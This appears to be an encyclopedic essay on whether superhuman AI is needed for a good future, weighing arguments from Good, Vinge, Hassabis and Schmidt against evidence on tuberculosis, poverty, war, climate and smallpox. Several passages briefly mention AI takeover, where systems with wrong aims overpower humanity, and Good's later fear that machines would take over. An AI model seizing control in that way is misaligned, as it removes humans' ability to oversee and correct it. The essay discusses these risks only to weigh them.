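# Is superhuman intelligence needed for a good future, or can human intelligence and institutions suffice?

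## What the question asks

Philosophers of technology and people who study humanity's long-term prospects ask whether a good future needs intelligence greater than human. Some writers argue that people have had intelligence, time and institutions for thousands of years and still have not made the world most of them want. They conclude that a good future requires something cleverer than people. Critics reply that what is missing is cooperation, money or will, and that human minds with better institutions could be enough. The dispute matters in practice because AI companies are trying to build machines that surpass people, and such machines would bring dangers of their own. Much of the disagreement depends on what "intelligence", "institution", "good future" and "needed" mean.

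### A disease with a cure

Doctors largely know what to do about tuberculosis. According to World Health Organization figures for 2025, summarised by Smith (2026) in *WHO report*, about 10.6 million people fell ill with the disease and 1.13 million died of it. Treatment succeeds in about 90% of patients whose infection responds to the standard drugs. But some 2.2 million of the people who fell ill were missing from the official counts because nobody diagnosed them or reported the diagnosis. Across 41 national surveys, 47% of affected households faced costs above a fifth of their yearly income. Shetty (2026), in *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*, puts total funding for prevention, diagnosis and treatment at $6.6 billion in 2025, or 30% of the annual target for 2027.

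Many of those deaths were probably not caused by a lack of cleverer minds. The patients needed a test, a course of drugs and a way to pay for both, and all of these exist. India makes its own rapid molecular test and has nearly 11,000 machines to run such tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Only political will and domestic funding can end global TB epidemic* (2026), but only 46% of its cases got a recommended rapid test in 2025. Results also vary a good deal between regions, and a gap in medical knowledge would not explain this, because the regions have access to the same medical science. Since 2015, the rate of new cases has fallen by 42% in Europe and 30% in Africa but risen by 13% in the Americas, according to Tribune Online's *10.6 million people develop TB, 1.1 million die globally in 2025* (2026). The comparison is rough, because regions differ in many ways besides their health programmes.

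Greater intelligence might still help, even if it did nothing to close the funding gap. Treatment works in only about 70% of patients whose tuberculosis resists rifampicin, the most effective first-line drug. Better researchers might improve on that, or even find a vaccine or drug so cheap that the gap no longer mattered. But research is also short of money. It received $1.2 billion in 2023, according to Tribune Online, against a target of $5 billion a year. Existing efforts have made some progress too. Deaths fell by 35% between 2015 and 2025, well short of the WHO's 75% target, and treatment has saved an estimated 86 million lives since 2000.

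A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits the result, so adding more of anything else changes little. In fighting tuberculosis, the bottleneck today seems to be delivery and payment more than knowledge. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether the same is true of other things people want from the future.

### Human-level and superhuman intelligence

Human-level intelligence means the range of reasoning and learning ability that individual people have today, without enhancement. The range includes both an average schoolchild and the best living mathematician. Superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every cognitive field, whether it belongs to a machine, an enhanced person or a group. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels only at chess.

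Neither border is sharp. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* argues that any exact threshold for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind) is arbitrary, because the step from narrow to general systems has already happened and everything after it is a matter of degree. That seems a fair objection to attempts to date the arrival of human-level AI. It is a weaker objection to the idea of superintelligence, which by definition exceeds human intelligence by a large margin.

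The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary, distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* gives an example: a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Machines could be much faster than human minds, since Bostrom estimates that digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons.

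A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The usual analogy is with other animals. A chimpanzee could not follow a contract dispute even with a hundred extra years, and people would be in a somewhat similar position relative to a quality superintelligence. This form of superintelligence is the hardest to reason about because nobody can give an example of a thought that only such a mind could have.

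A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. *Collective superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry by Leo and Pablo, gives Bostrom's condition that the whole must vastly outstrip any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. This form suits work that people can split into parts, do in parallel and check separately. A Lifeboat Foundation summary gives the examples of building a space shuttle, where different engineers work on different components, and running a hamburger chain. Adding members or organising them better can strengthen such a system. Bostrom thinks any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so they could all achieve the same things in the end, though they do different things well at first.

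Collective superintelligence complicates the question, because groups of people already do things that no individual can. In a talk reported in Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, because corporations, democracies, religions and cultures have abilities that individuals lack. In *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?*, the economist Brad DeLong likewise calls humanity's collective brain a superintelligence that people have already built.

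If they are right about the word, a good future may well need superhuman intelligence, but humanity already has it, so that need is no longer a reason to build something new. The 1.13 million tuberculosis deaths would also have happened in a world full of superintelligence, which counts against the view that superintelligence would be enough. Bostrom avoids this problem by setting the threshold at the level of the early twenty-first century. He accepts that present humanity could count as approaching superintelligence by the standard of the Pleistocene, the age of the early hunter-gatherers, but he uses today's standard. One participant in the reading group found that unsatisfying because, if the word marks a different level of ability for each kind of entity, it is not obvious why crossing the threshold should matter.

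The simplest fix is to count existing organisations as part of human intelligence. The question is then whether a good future needs a large step beyond what people can now do, alone or in existing groups. There is some independent reason to draw the line there, since organisations do not outperform individuals at everything. They are slow, for example. *Superintelligence 5* describes someone stealing chewing gum from a shop. An employee reacts at the speed of one person, and the company contributes only the procedures it wrote months or years earlier. Weyl's point still holds under this definition. If much of what passes for human intelligence lies in the arrangements between people, then changing those arrangements can raise it without changing anyone's brain.

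### Institutions that exist and institutions people could build

An institution is a lasting set of rules with some means of enforcement. States, markets, courts, treaties and scientific communities are all institutions. Scientific communities enforce their rules mainly by ignoring people who break them or refusing to publish their work. The claim that existing institutions cannot deliver a good future is much weaker than the claim that no institution people could build would deliver one, and writers on both sides conflate the two.

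Weyl's examples show the gap between what existing institutions can achieve and what new ones might. Under the Kaizen system, which Japan introduced after the Second World War, factory workers received selected information about the wider production process and their place in it, which helped them improve their own step. Taiwan's government has used Polis, a tool that shows people which clusters of opinion their posts fall into and where apparently opposed views overlap. Neither invention made any participant cleverer. Someone assessing what the world's existing institutions could achieve a few years before either invention appeared would have missed it. It is less clear how much the examples prove, since Weyl's description of Polis as a kind of vaccine against polarisation is an advocate's view and not a measurement of what happened to Taiwanese politics.

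"Could build" also needs a limit, because otherwise it would include any institution we can describe, such as a world government that never errs and that everybody obeys. A reasonable test is whether people of ordinary ability could design the institution, persuade enough others to accept it, and keep it running after its founders have gone. Persuasion is often the hard part. Governments already know how to fund tuberculosis care, for example, so paying for it takes no new design. Defenders of human institutions can cite the 14% rise in domestic spending on the disease in 2025, to $5.6 billion, while sceptics can cite the 14% cut in international donor funding that year, to $940 million.

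### Three grades of desirable future

"A good future" can mean at least three things, and they make very different demands.

The most modest standard for a good future is secure survival, in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. Writers on the subject call this existential security. A second standard is the removal of evils that almost everyone condemns, such as deaths from curable disease, famine, slavery and wars that none of the parties wanted. The most ambitious standard is a near-best future, one close to the best that anyone could attain. This is far more demanding, since a world could be free of all such evils and still fall well short of what it could have been.

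These grades have no simple order. A civilisation might last a million years but keep slaves throughout, or abolish hunger and tuberculosis but then die out in an engineered pandemic.

The answer may well differ between grades. People know what success against the agreed evils looks like, and have had some. A country that misses its tuberculosis target can try again the following year. A failure to survive is final, and humanity also has to survive technologies that do not exist yet, so superhuman foresight might matter more there. But superintelligence could also end human control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, includes among the dangers an AI takeover, in which systems with the wrong aims overpower humanity. A step that helps with one grade may therefore put another at risk.

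The near-best future raises a further difficulty because people disagree about what would be best. The Forethought paper says that future societies may have to settle the rights of digital beings and the division of resources beyond Earth. Human-level minds might never work out the right answers, and people might reject them if a greater mind did. Someone could consistently believe that superintelligence is unnecessary for ending tuberculosis, doubtful as a route to survival, and indispensable for a near-best future, and neither yes nor no would accurately describe that view.

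### Helpful, sufficient and required

The last word to define is "needed", which is different from "helpful" or "sufficient". Suppose a family wants a good dinner and is thinking of hiring a professional chef. The chef would help, because the food would probably be better, but would not be sufficient if the cupboard were empty or the family could not agree on what to eat. The chef would not be needed if somebody at home could follow a recipe. If the family wanted one of the finest meals in the city, however, the chef may be needed, so the answer again depends on the grade of outcome they want.

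Each of the three claims about superhuman intelligence calls for its own kind of evidence:

- To show that it would be helpful, one has to show that results improve when ability increases and other things stay as they are. This is the easiest of the three to support. Tuberculosis already offers some evidence, in the 30% or so of treatments for drug-resistant disease that fail.
- To show that it would be sufficient, one has to show that every other obstacle would give way too, including lack of money, refusal to cooperate and bad aims. A single case of great ability with a bad outcome counts against the claim.
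- To show that it is required, one has to rule out every other route to the same goal, including routes through institutions that nobody has yet invented. A single case in which people reached the goal without it refutes the claim for that goal.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a common form of the sufficiency claim, in which everything depends on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good). On this view, if alignment fails, humanity permanently loses control, and if it succeeds, the AI solves all the remaining problems. The paper disagrees, arguing that some of these problems will arrive before an aligned superintelligence does, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power afterwards, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Bostrom notes, in a passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth,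 that his definition does not imply that a society with greater collective intelligence is better off, or even wiser.

The argument for building superintelligence depends most on the claim that it is required, which is also the hardest claim to establish. People's failures so far are only indirect evidence for this claim, because it is about everything people could do. The claim also needs a deadline, because a goal that human effort would reach in five hundred years does not strictly require superintelligence, though that does not help people who are ill now. The three claims are logically separate. Superintelligence might be required for a goal but not sufficient for it, just as a car needs a key to start but also needs fuel. It might also be sufficient but not required, if it were a faster way to achieve something people would have managed anyway.

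### Artificial intelligence in late 2026

For most of the time that philosophers have discussed superintelligence, no machine came near a person's general ability, but that has changed quickly. In March 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* said there was "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within ten years. It reported that the best models of early 2023 did little better than guessing on science questions that require reasoning, and that two years later the best models outscored experts with doctorates. It also projected that if the trends of that time continued until AI contributed as much to research as people do, AI's contribution would then grow at least 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5% a year for total human research effort.

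That forecast may prove too fast, since it depends on several separate trends all continuing. But the systems have kept improving since the paper appeared. As of late 2026, they outperform most experts in some fields but remain uneven in others, so they don't yet meet the definition above, which requires a wide margin in almost every field. The paper predicted that this unevenness would continue for a while, with faster gains in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, which relies on slow and expensive experiments. If its ten-year estimate is even roughly right, today's governments and companies will decide whether to build superintelligence.

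## The argument that superhuman intelligence is needed, and who has made it

Supporters usually make the argument from humanity's past failures in a sentence or two, in interviews or in papers about something else, and different people leave out different parts of it. In full, this track-record argument has five premises:

1. There are features of the world that people broadly want, such as peace and the end of curable disease.
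2. Humans and their institutions have not produced them.
3. The best explanation is a limit of human intelligence.
4. Accumulated knowledge, better institutions and better tools cannot lift that limit.
5. Superhuman intelligence would lift it.

The conclusion is that the world people want requires superhuman intelligence.

### How the steps fit together

Premises 1 and 2 are about what people want and what has happened so far, and tuberculosis fits both.

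Premise 3 is an inference to the best explanation, so it is only as strong as the case against other explanations. People may have failed to end war because they aren't clever enough, but it may also be because the two sides want incompatible things, or because the people who would have to make the sacrifices aren't the ones who would benefit.

The word "required" depends mostly on premise 4, which has to rule out even the institutions and tools that nobody has invented yet.

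Without premise 5, the argument would show only that people can't get what they want, and would give no reason to think anything else could get it for them. Even with premise 5, the argument doesn't show that superintelligence would be sufficient.

Even if superintelligence is required for a good future, it doesn't follow that it should be built. A patient may need an operation to walk again and still be right to refuse it, if it kills a third of the people who have it or if a safer version is likely in a few years. Similarly, someone could accept all five premises and still oppose building superintelligence because the risk was too high. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) thought control was the decisive matter in an intelligence explosion, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond human ability. They expected enormous benefits from a controlled explosion, but thought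 an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value.

The case for building superhuman intelligence is strongest when the goal is survival, because people who will otherwise die have less to lose if it proves dangerous. I. J. Good made a claim of this kind in the 1960s.

### I. J. Good's *deus ex machina*

Good was a British mathematician and statistician who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. He wrote about very intelligent machines over several decades, and his view of them changed.

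Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted that a good enough machine could design a better one and so set off an "explosion". People would then hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer have to work. He thought the outcome could be either a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He was forecasting what machines would be able to do, as in premise 5, and did not claim that people could not manage without them.

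He went further in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a 1962 chapter. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, people could then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Medicine would then make major advances every month.

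Good expected such machines to help with politics too. If they had the right motivation, they could make "useful political and economic suggestions", and people would at last have "an effective *deus ex machina*", the god whom ancient playwrights lowered onto the stage to settle a plot that the human characters couldn't. Good required that the suggestions be sensible and that the machines come in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". The second condition is a joke, but it concedes that good advice changes nothing unless people take it. If governments ignore good advice because the advisers lack status, they need a more impressive adviser, but not necessarily a cleverer one.

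Good also said that the machines would have to make such suggestions to compensate for problems they had caused. He expected overpopulation once they had eliminated disease, and unemployment once they had designed efficient robots. These problems can't count as reasons to build the machines, because people would have them only after building the machines.

His boldest proposal was that there should eventually be only one such oracle, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought the machines would "presumably" decide at a summit conference to join into one, and this might be a route to world government. He noted that machines would have an advantage over human committees, which have to communicate through slow speech. The passage is partly playful, but it assumes that cleverer parties would cooperate where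 people don't, and that assumption matters a great deal to the argument. The only support he offered for it was that machines would communicate faster. Faster communication would help two machines that were inclined to agree, but it might only reveal disagreements sooner between machines built to serve rival governments.

Good wrote that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope for explosive progress would be men and women specially bred for intelligence, though he thought there was probably no such ceiling. In a note at the end of the chapter, the editor warned that some problems might remain intractable even for a very high-quality artificial intelligence. The editor's example was psychical research, the study of telepathy and similar claims, in which many of the best scientists had made no decisive progress for decades. Most scientists today would say that there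 was nothing to find, so the example also shows, though the editor did not intend it to, that people sometimes fail at a task because it is impossible.

### "The survival of man"

The most famous version came three years later, when Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) began with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He meant a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and in January 1963.

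Good's opening sentence states the conclusion of the track-record argument for the most modest grade of good future, secure survival, and the word "early" sets a deadline. But Good gives no reasons with it, and his next sentence is about how to design the machine. The filmmaker James Barrat suggests what the reasons were in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on AI. He thinks Good saw humanity as beset by problems such as the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, which were so complex that only better thinking could save it. On that reading, Good blamed a limit of intelligence that he thought people could not overcome by themselves. This is plausible, but the explanation is Barrat's. In a passage Barrat quotes, Good made the weaker claim that the machines would create social problems and "might" be able to solve them, along with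 those that microbes and people had caused.

Good also says in the paper that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Barrat points out that writers who quote this line often leave out its condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. So Good saw that needing the machine did not make it safe to build. He proposed getting the safety instructions from the machine, which helps only if people can trust what it tells them.

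Good's predicted dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen by 1978, and in the later paper he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, and humanity survived the Cold War without one. This is some evidence against the claim that survival depended on building one early, but not strong evidence, because humanity could have survived by luck even if the risk was high.

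By the end of the decade Good was giving the dangers more attention. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), he suggested starting an association to deal with them. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerised international cooperation, and seems to have still hoped that computers could help governments cooperate.

Good later lost much of that hope. In 1998, the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a short biography. His assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy. In it, Good recalled his sentence about the survival of man and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

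Good became less optimistic, and he also changed his view of international rivalry. In 1962 he treated the rivalry between America and Russia as a problem for the machines to solve, but by 1998 international rivalry was his reason for expecting people to lose control of them. If nations compete too fiercely to build the machines carefully, they may build machines that can't be trusted to end the competition. Good's later view is compatible with all five premises, but it undermines the conclusion that people should build the machine.

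### Vinge and Yudkowsky

Good said little about why ordinary progress would not be enough. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the word "singularity" for the break in history that would follow the creation of superhuman intelligence. In an aside about the word's meaning in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that without superhuman minds there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". This comes close to premise 4, since it implies that knowledge and tools could keep piling up without people being able to make good use of them. Tuberculosis drugs are an example of such underused riches, though government funding might do as much to fix that as superhuman intelligence would.

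Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, offered a reason to think that greater intelligence would overcome obstacles that people find immovable. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, he describes a problem's difficulty as relative to whoever is solving it. People are quickly bored by problems that could occupy apes for years. Someone who had mastered the ordinary Rubik's Cube would find a four-dimensional version a new challenge, while a much smarter being might see it as the same puzzle and lose interest. If the difficulty of ending war and poverty also depends on the solver, their long history is weak evidence of how hard they are in themselves, because only human minds have worked on them so far.

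That supports premise 5 and also makes premise 3 more believable, because a person can't easily tell an impossible problem from one slightly beyond human reach. However, the essay is about whether very intelligent beings would get bored, and its example is a cube puzzle with a single solver. Unlike a cube, the parties to a war have interests, and one of them may understand a proposed settlement and still prefer to fight. Relative difficulty also doesn't establish premise 4. If small gains in ability can make hard problems easy, a well-organised group of people, or a person with good software, might gain enough to solve them.

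The investor Peter Thiel said in 2009 that his biggest fear for the future was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, according to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*. He thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. He later contributed £1.4 million of the £2 million that the AI company DeepMind raised early on. His worry is a reason to develop technology quickly, but it doesn't show that superhuman intelligence is needed to invent it.

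### Hassabis on human behaviour

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and now leads Google's AI work, has made the fullest recent version of the argument. He told a London conference in 2018 that he would be very pessimistic about the world if something like AI were not on its way, according to VSoft Systems' *Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis* (2018). He said progress was nowhere near fast enough on climate change, sustainability, inequality, disease or healthcare, so the world needed an exponential improvement in either human behaviour or technology. By better behaviour he meant less selfishness and short-termism, and more collaboration and generosity. Given the state of geopolitics, he didn't expect that soon, so the improvement would have to come from technology. He presented the same choice a few months later in an interview with Whipple, *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*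 (2018), and added Alzheimer's disease to the list of problems.

Hassabis states the first two premises openly, but he attributes several of the problems to selfishness and short-termism, which differs from premise 3. These are failings of character and incentive, and clever people have them too. His argument can work without premise 3. If AI helped researchers make clean energy cheaper than coal, selfish people would buy it to save money, and the climate would benefit without anybody becoming more generous. Technology would then substitute for cooperation. This seems a stronger argument than the version with premise 3, because it doesn't require anyone to show that a lack of intelligence causes wars and emissions.

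Instead, it needs a reason to think that only AI could bring the technology in time, and that the AI would have to be superhuman. Hassabis offers more support for the first claim than for the second. In 2018 he called AI "a very powerful tool", and he was most excited about using it to search through huge numbers of possible materials and drugs. Tool AI, meaning systems that are powerful in a limited task or under close human direction, might be enough for those searches. If better tools would be enough to bring the technology in time, premise 4 is false. Hassabis's long-term aim is artificial general intelligence, but in an interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he defined this as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. That is a human-level standard, although he clearly expects such systems to do things people haven't managed.

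In the same interview, Hassabis made his strongest statement on climate change, saying he thought only more technology would solve it because people would not organise collective action quickly enough. He said he would be very worried about society if he didn't know that something as transformative as AI was coming, and he compared AI to the cavalry. The interviewer then pressed him on inequality, one of the items on his 2018 list. Hassabis replied that abundant energy and materials would remove a major source of inequality, but that people would probably still want power, and politics would have to deal with that. So by his own account, technology would not be sufficient for everything he had hoped it would help with.

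### Schmidt's bet on AI

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a narrower case in October 2024. Asked whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy and still keep to its climate goals, he said the world would miss them anyway because "we're not organized to do it", according to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*. He said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Business Insider also reported him saying that conservation would not be enough to meet the goals.

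Schmidt applies premise 2 to a single goal, and his explanation is about organisation. He doesn't say why people couldn't organise themselves better, or why a solution from AI would need less organising than existing solutions. He presents relying on AI as a bet, and doesn't say that it is required or certain to succeed.

The remark also treats the climate goals as all or nothing. Missing a target by a little does less harm than missing it by a lot, so extra emissions from data centres matter even if the world is going to miss its goals anyway. Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI* took Schmidt's answer as excusing the technology industry's rising emissions, and noted that he funds the think tank that hosted the event. He had also founded a company that develops AI-powered drones. His interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to give his confidence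 little weight without further evidence.

### The missing premise about intelligence

In a 2026 essay, the blogger Sean Goedecke says that many AI researchers took from Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch the idea that people suffer because they are too foolish to coordinate, and that a mind much smarter than theirs could coordinate on everyone's behalf. Neither Hassabis nor Schmidt says that people fail because they aren't intelligent enough. The argument Goedecke describes supplies both premise 3 and premise 5. It also requires the superintelligence to be a single decision-maker with no rivals, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects in his essays that many AI systems will work in parallel.

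Goedecke thinks the belief is mistaken, because people refuse to cooperate when refusing benefits them, however clever they are. He is describing a view he opposes, and he does not survey what researchers think. But the belief would fill the gap in Hassabis's and Schmidt's versions of the argument, because it attributes being "not organised" to limited intelligence.

### Collective action before the machines arrive

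Hassabis is pessimistic about the climate because countries don't cooperate enough, but he says AI needs the same kind of cooperation. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, he said that rules to control AI work only when most nations agree to them, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He added that such agreement seemed very difficult to reach, and gave climate as the example. By 2026 he was calling for more international coordination on AI regulation within five to ten years and warning that the coming decade left humanity "little margin for error", as The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) reported. He also worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading AI companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

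These views are consistent if agreement on AI is easier to reach than agreement on climate. It might be, because only a few companies and governments can build the most powerful systems, whereas almost everybody burns fuel. But the more someone stresses that people can't act together in time, the harder it is to argue for building a technology that is safe only if they do. In 1998 Good drew the pessimistic conclusion from much the same observation.

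## What human societies have and have not achieved

The second premise of the track-record argument is that people and their institutions have not produced the world most people want. Supporters usually defend this premise by listing unsolved problems, as Hassabis does. Such a list doesn't establish much by itself, because even a quickly improving society would have unsolved problems. It matters more what people want, how much of it they already have, and whether they are getting more.

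### What people say they want

Most surveys of well-being ask how people are doing rather than what they want. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tried to measure wants directly. Their survey covered 126 aspects of life and 3,358 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Respondents rated their current level of an aspect from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes, such as four more points of one aspect or six more of another. The economists used over a million such choices to estimate how much people value one extra point of each aspect.

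Family well-being, financial security and health ranked highest, with values typically 5 to 20 times the average. Children's health scored 67 times the average, while satisfaction with one's own life scored only about twice. Status ranked in the bottom tenth, as did global public goods, whose benefits the whole world shares.

The respondents were Americans who were whiter, more educated and poorer than Americans in general. Another version of the abstract by Benjamin and colleagues reports only 896 respondents, though the main finding is the same. The ranking might also differ in a country at war, because people tend to value an extra point of something more when they have little of it. Still, the ranking is a problem for the usual form of the argument, which relies on examples such as peace and the climate. If these respondents are at all typical, people most want their families to be healthy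 and able to pay the bills, and human societies have done much better at that.

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) is far larger but measures how people say they are doing. Its first wave surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries. Twelve questions, each on a scale from 0 to 10, covered happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. National averages ran from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia, with the United States at 7.11 and Nigeria at 7.37. Members of the team wrote in Christianity Today that richer countries often score lower.

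People in different countries may use such scales differently, so the gap between Japan and Indonesia may partly reflect how people answer surveys. But every country's average was above the midpoint. By their own account, most people seem to have lives that are fairly good but could be much better. Wealth and long life don't guarantee high ratings, since the Japanese have plenty of both.

### Health and poverty

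The usual historical estimates are that about 40% of children died before their fifth birthday around 1800. By 1990, about 9% did. The rate has fallen by over 60% since then, according to the United Nations report *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (UN IGME, 2026), so it is now below 4%. Over the same two centuries, average life expectancy rose from about 30 years to about 73. It fell by nearly two years during the COVID-19 pandemic and has since recovered.

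These are enormous gains in what Benjamin's respondents valued most, but they are incomplete and have slowed. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows as 4.9 million children die* (2026) estimates that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024. Proven, low-cost measures could have prevented most of those deaths. Since 2015, the decline in child mortality has slowed by more than 60%.

Poverty has followed a similar course. Around 60% of people lived in extreme poverty in 1950, according to the World Bank's *Extreme poverty*. The number fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty*, largely because of economic growth in East and South Asia. The 1990 and 2026 figures count people living on less than $3.00 a day, adjusted for local prices, a line the World Bank adopted in 2025. The World Bank says that the new line and new data raised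 its count for 2022 from 713 million to 838 million, so older figures are no longer comparable.

That 811 million is one person in ten, and the share has not changed since 2019. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) estimates that 243 million fewer people would be poor today if the pace of 2000 to 2013 had continued. If growth continues at the rates of the past decade, more people will be poor in 2030 than now. Many of those who escaped poverty are not secure; 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day.

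The World Bank blames the slowdown on weak growth, debt, the pandemic, conflict and extreme weather. Mahler (2026), in *Extreme Poverty*, adds that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, often because of conflict and weak governance. Better ideas might help with several of these problems, especially growth. But other countries have already ended mass poverty, so the poorest countries mostly lack conditions that exist elsewhere.

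### War, weapons and the climate

The figures for war have recently become much worse. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University's conflict database (*UCDP*, 2026). *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure of more than 255,000. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, puts deaths in 2024 at 188,000 and calls 2025 the third deadliest year since 1989. The Uppsala researchers counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since their data begin in 1946. Eight of these were between states, up from two in 2023.

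Over a longer period, the share of people killed by war has fallen sharply. The Second World War killed perhaps 70 million people in six years, or roughly one person in 200 each year. In 2025, organised violence killed about one in 33,000. The comparison overstates the decline, since the wartime figure includes famine and disease and the 2025 figure covers only direct killing, but the difference is far too large for that to explain it. A few enormous wars account for most war deaths in modern history, so eighty years without another could reflect better institutions or good luck.

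Governments behave as if peace is insecure. They spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025, 2.9% more than in 2024 after inflation, according to SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm. Spending fell in the United States but rose 9.2% in the rest of the world, according to *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The global total was $352 per person and more than 400 times what the world spent on preventing, diagnosing and treating tuberculosis. It was 2.5% of world output, a smaller share than during the Cold War.

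Greenhouse gas emissions are some of the strongest evidence for the second premise. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), which reports on the UN's annual review. That is roughly 50% more than in 1990. The UN figure is almost the same as for 2024 and is too uncertain to show whether emissions have peaked. A European Union database shows a 0.9% rise to a record, according to Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026).

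Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, and the UN now says the world will pass that limit. Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Even the path with the smallest overshoot requires cutting emissions by 18% by 2030, and countries' pledges would cut them by only 5% to 8%. The gap between pledges and policies narrowed in the latest review largely because the United States left the Paris Agreement and the UN stopped counting its pledge. People have managed global environmental problems before, as with the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, but they have known about the danger of climate change for decades and emissions are still near their highest level ever.

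### Smallpox

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century and has killed nobody since 1978. People eradicated it without superhuman intelligence. But it was officially declared eradicated 184 years after the first vaccine, and it isn't obvious how much of that delay came from a lack of knowledge.

The English doctor Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that infection with cowpox, a mild disease, protected people against smallpox. Eradication soon became a goal, and in 1806 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Jenner that future nations would know of smallpox only from history. But the vaccine quickly lost its strength in hot weather, and passing it from one person's arm to another's sometimes spread other diseases. Around 1950, Leslie Collier, a scientist in London, worked out how to freeze-dry the vaccine in large quantities so that it would keep in the tropics. Until then, for about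 150 years, much of the world lacked knowledge it needed to use the vaccine effectively.

In Europe and North America, a lack of knowledge was less of an obstacle to eliminating smallpox. England made vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853, but many parents resisted. Both regions were largely free of smallpox by the early 1950s, while it continued to kill people in poorer countries.

After that, the delay was mostly due to money and priorities. In 1953 the WHO's member states rejected a proposal for a global campaign. They agreed to one in 1959 at the Soviet Union's urging, but gave it few staff and little money. In 1967, when smallpox was still infecting at least ten million people a year, they started again with a proper budget of about $2.4 million a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The intensified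 campaign cost about $300 million in total, which, even after adjusting for inflation, is less than the world now spends on its armed forces in a day.

New ideas did help the smallpox campaign in the 1960s. A forked needle let the same amount of vaccine protect about four times as many people, and a health worker could learn to use it in minutes. In eastern Nigeria, a team led by William Foege ran short of vaccine in late 1966, so they traced each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it instead of everybody. This worked so well that it became the campaign's main strategy.

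The English city of Leicester had used a similar method in the late nineteenth century, isolating patients and following up their contacts. Nobody based a worldwide campaign on it for some eighty years. A supporter of the track-record argument could reasonably call this delay a failure of intelligence, since a much cleverer mind might have seen the method's potential in 1880. But that mind would still have had to persuade governments, many of them colonial, to pay for finding every outbreak among poor people far away.

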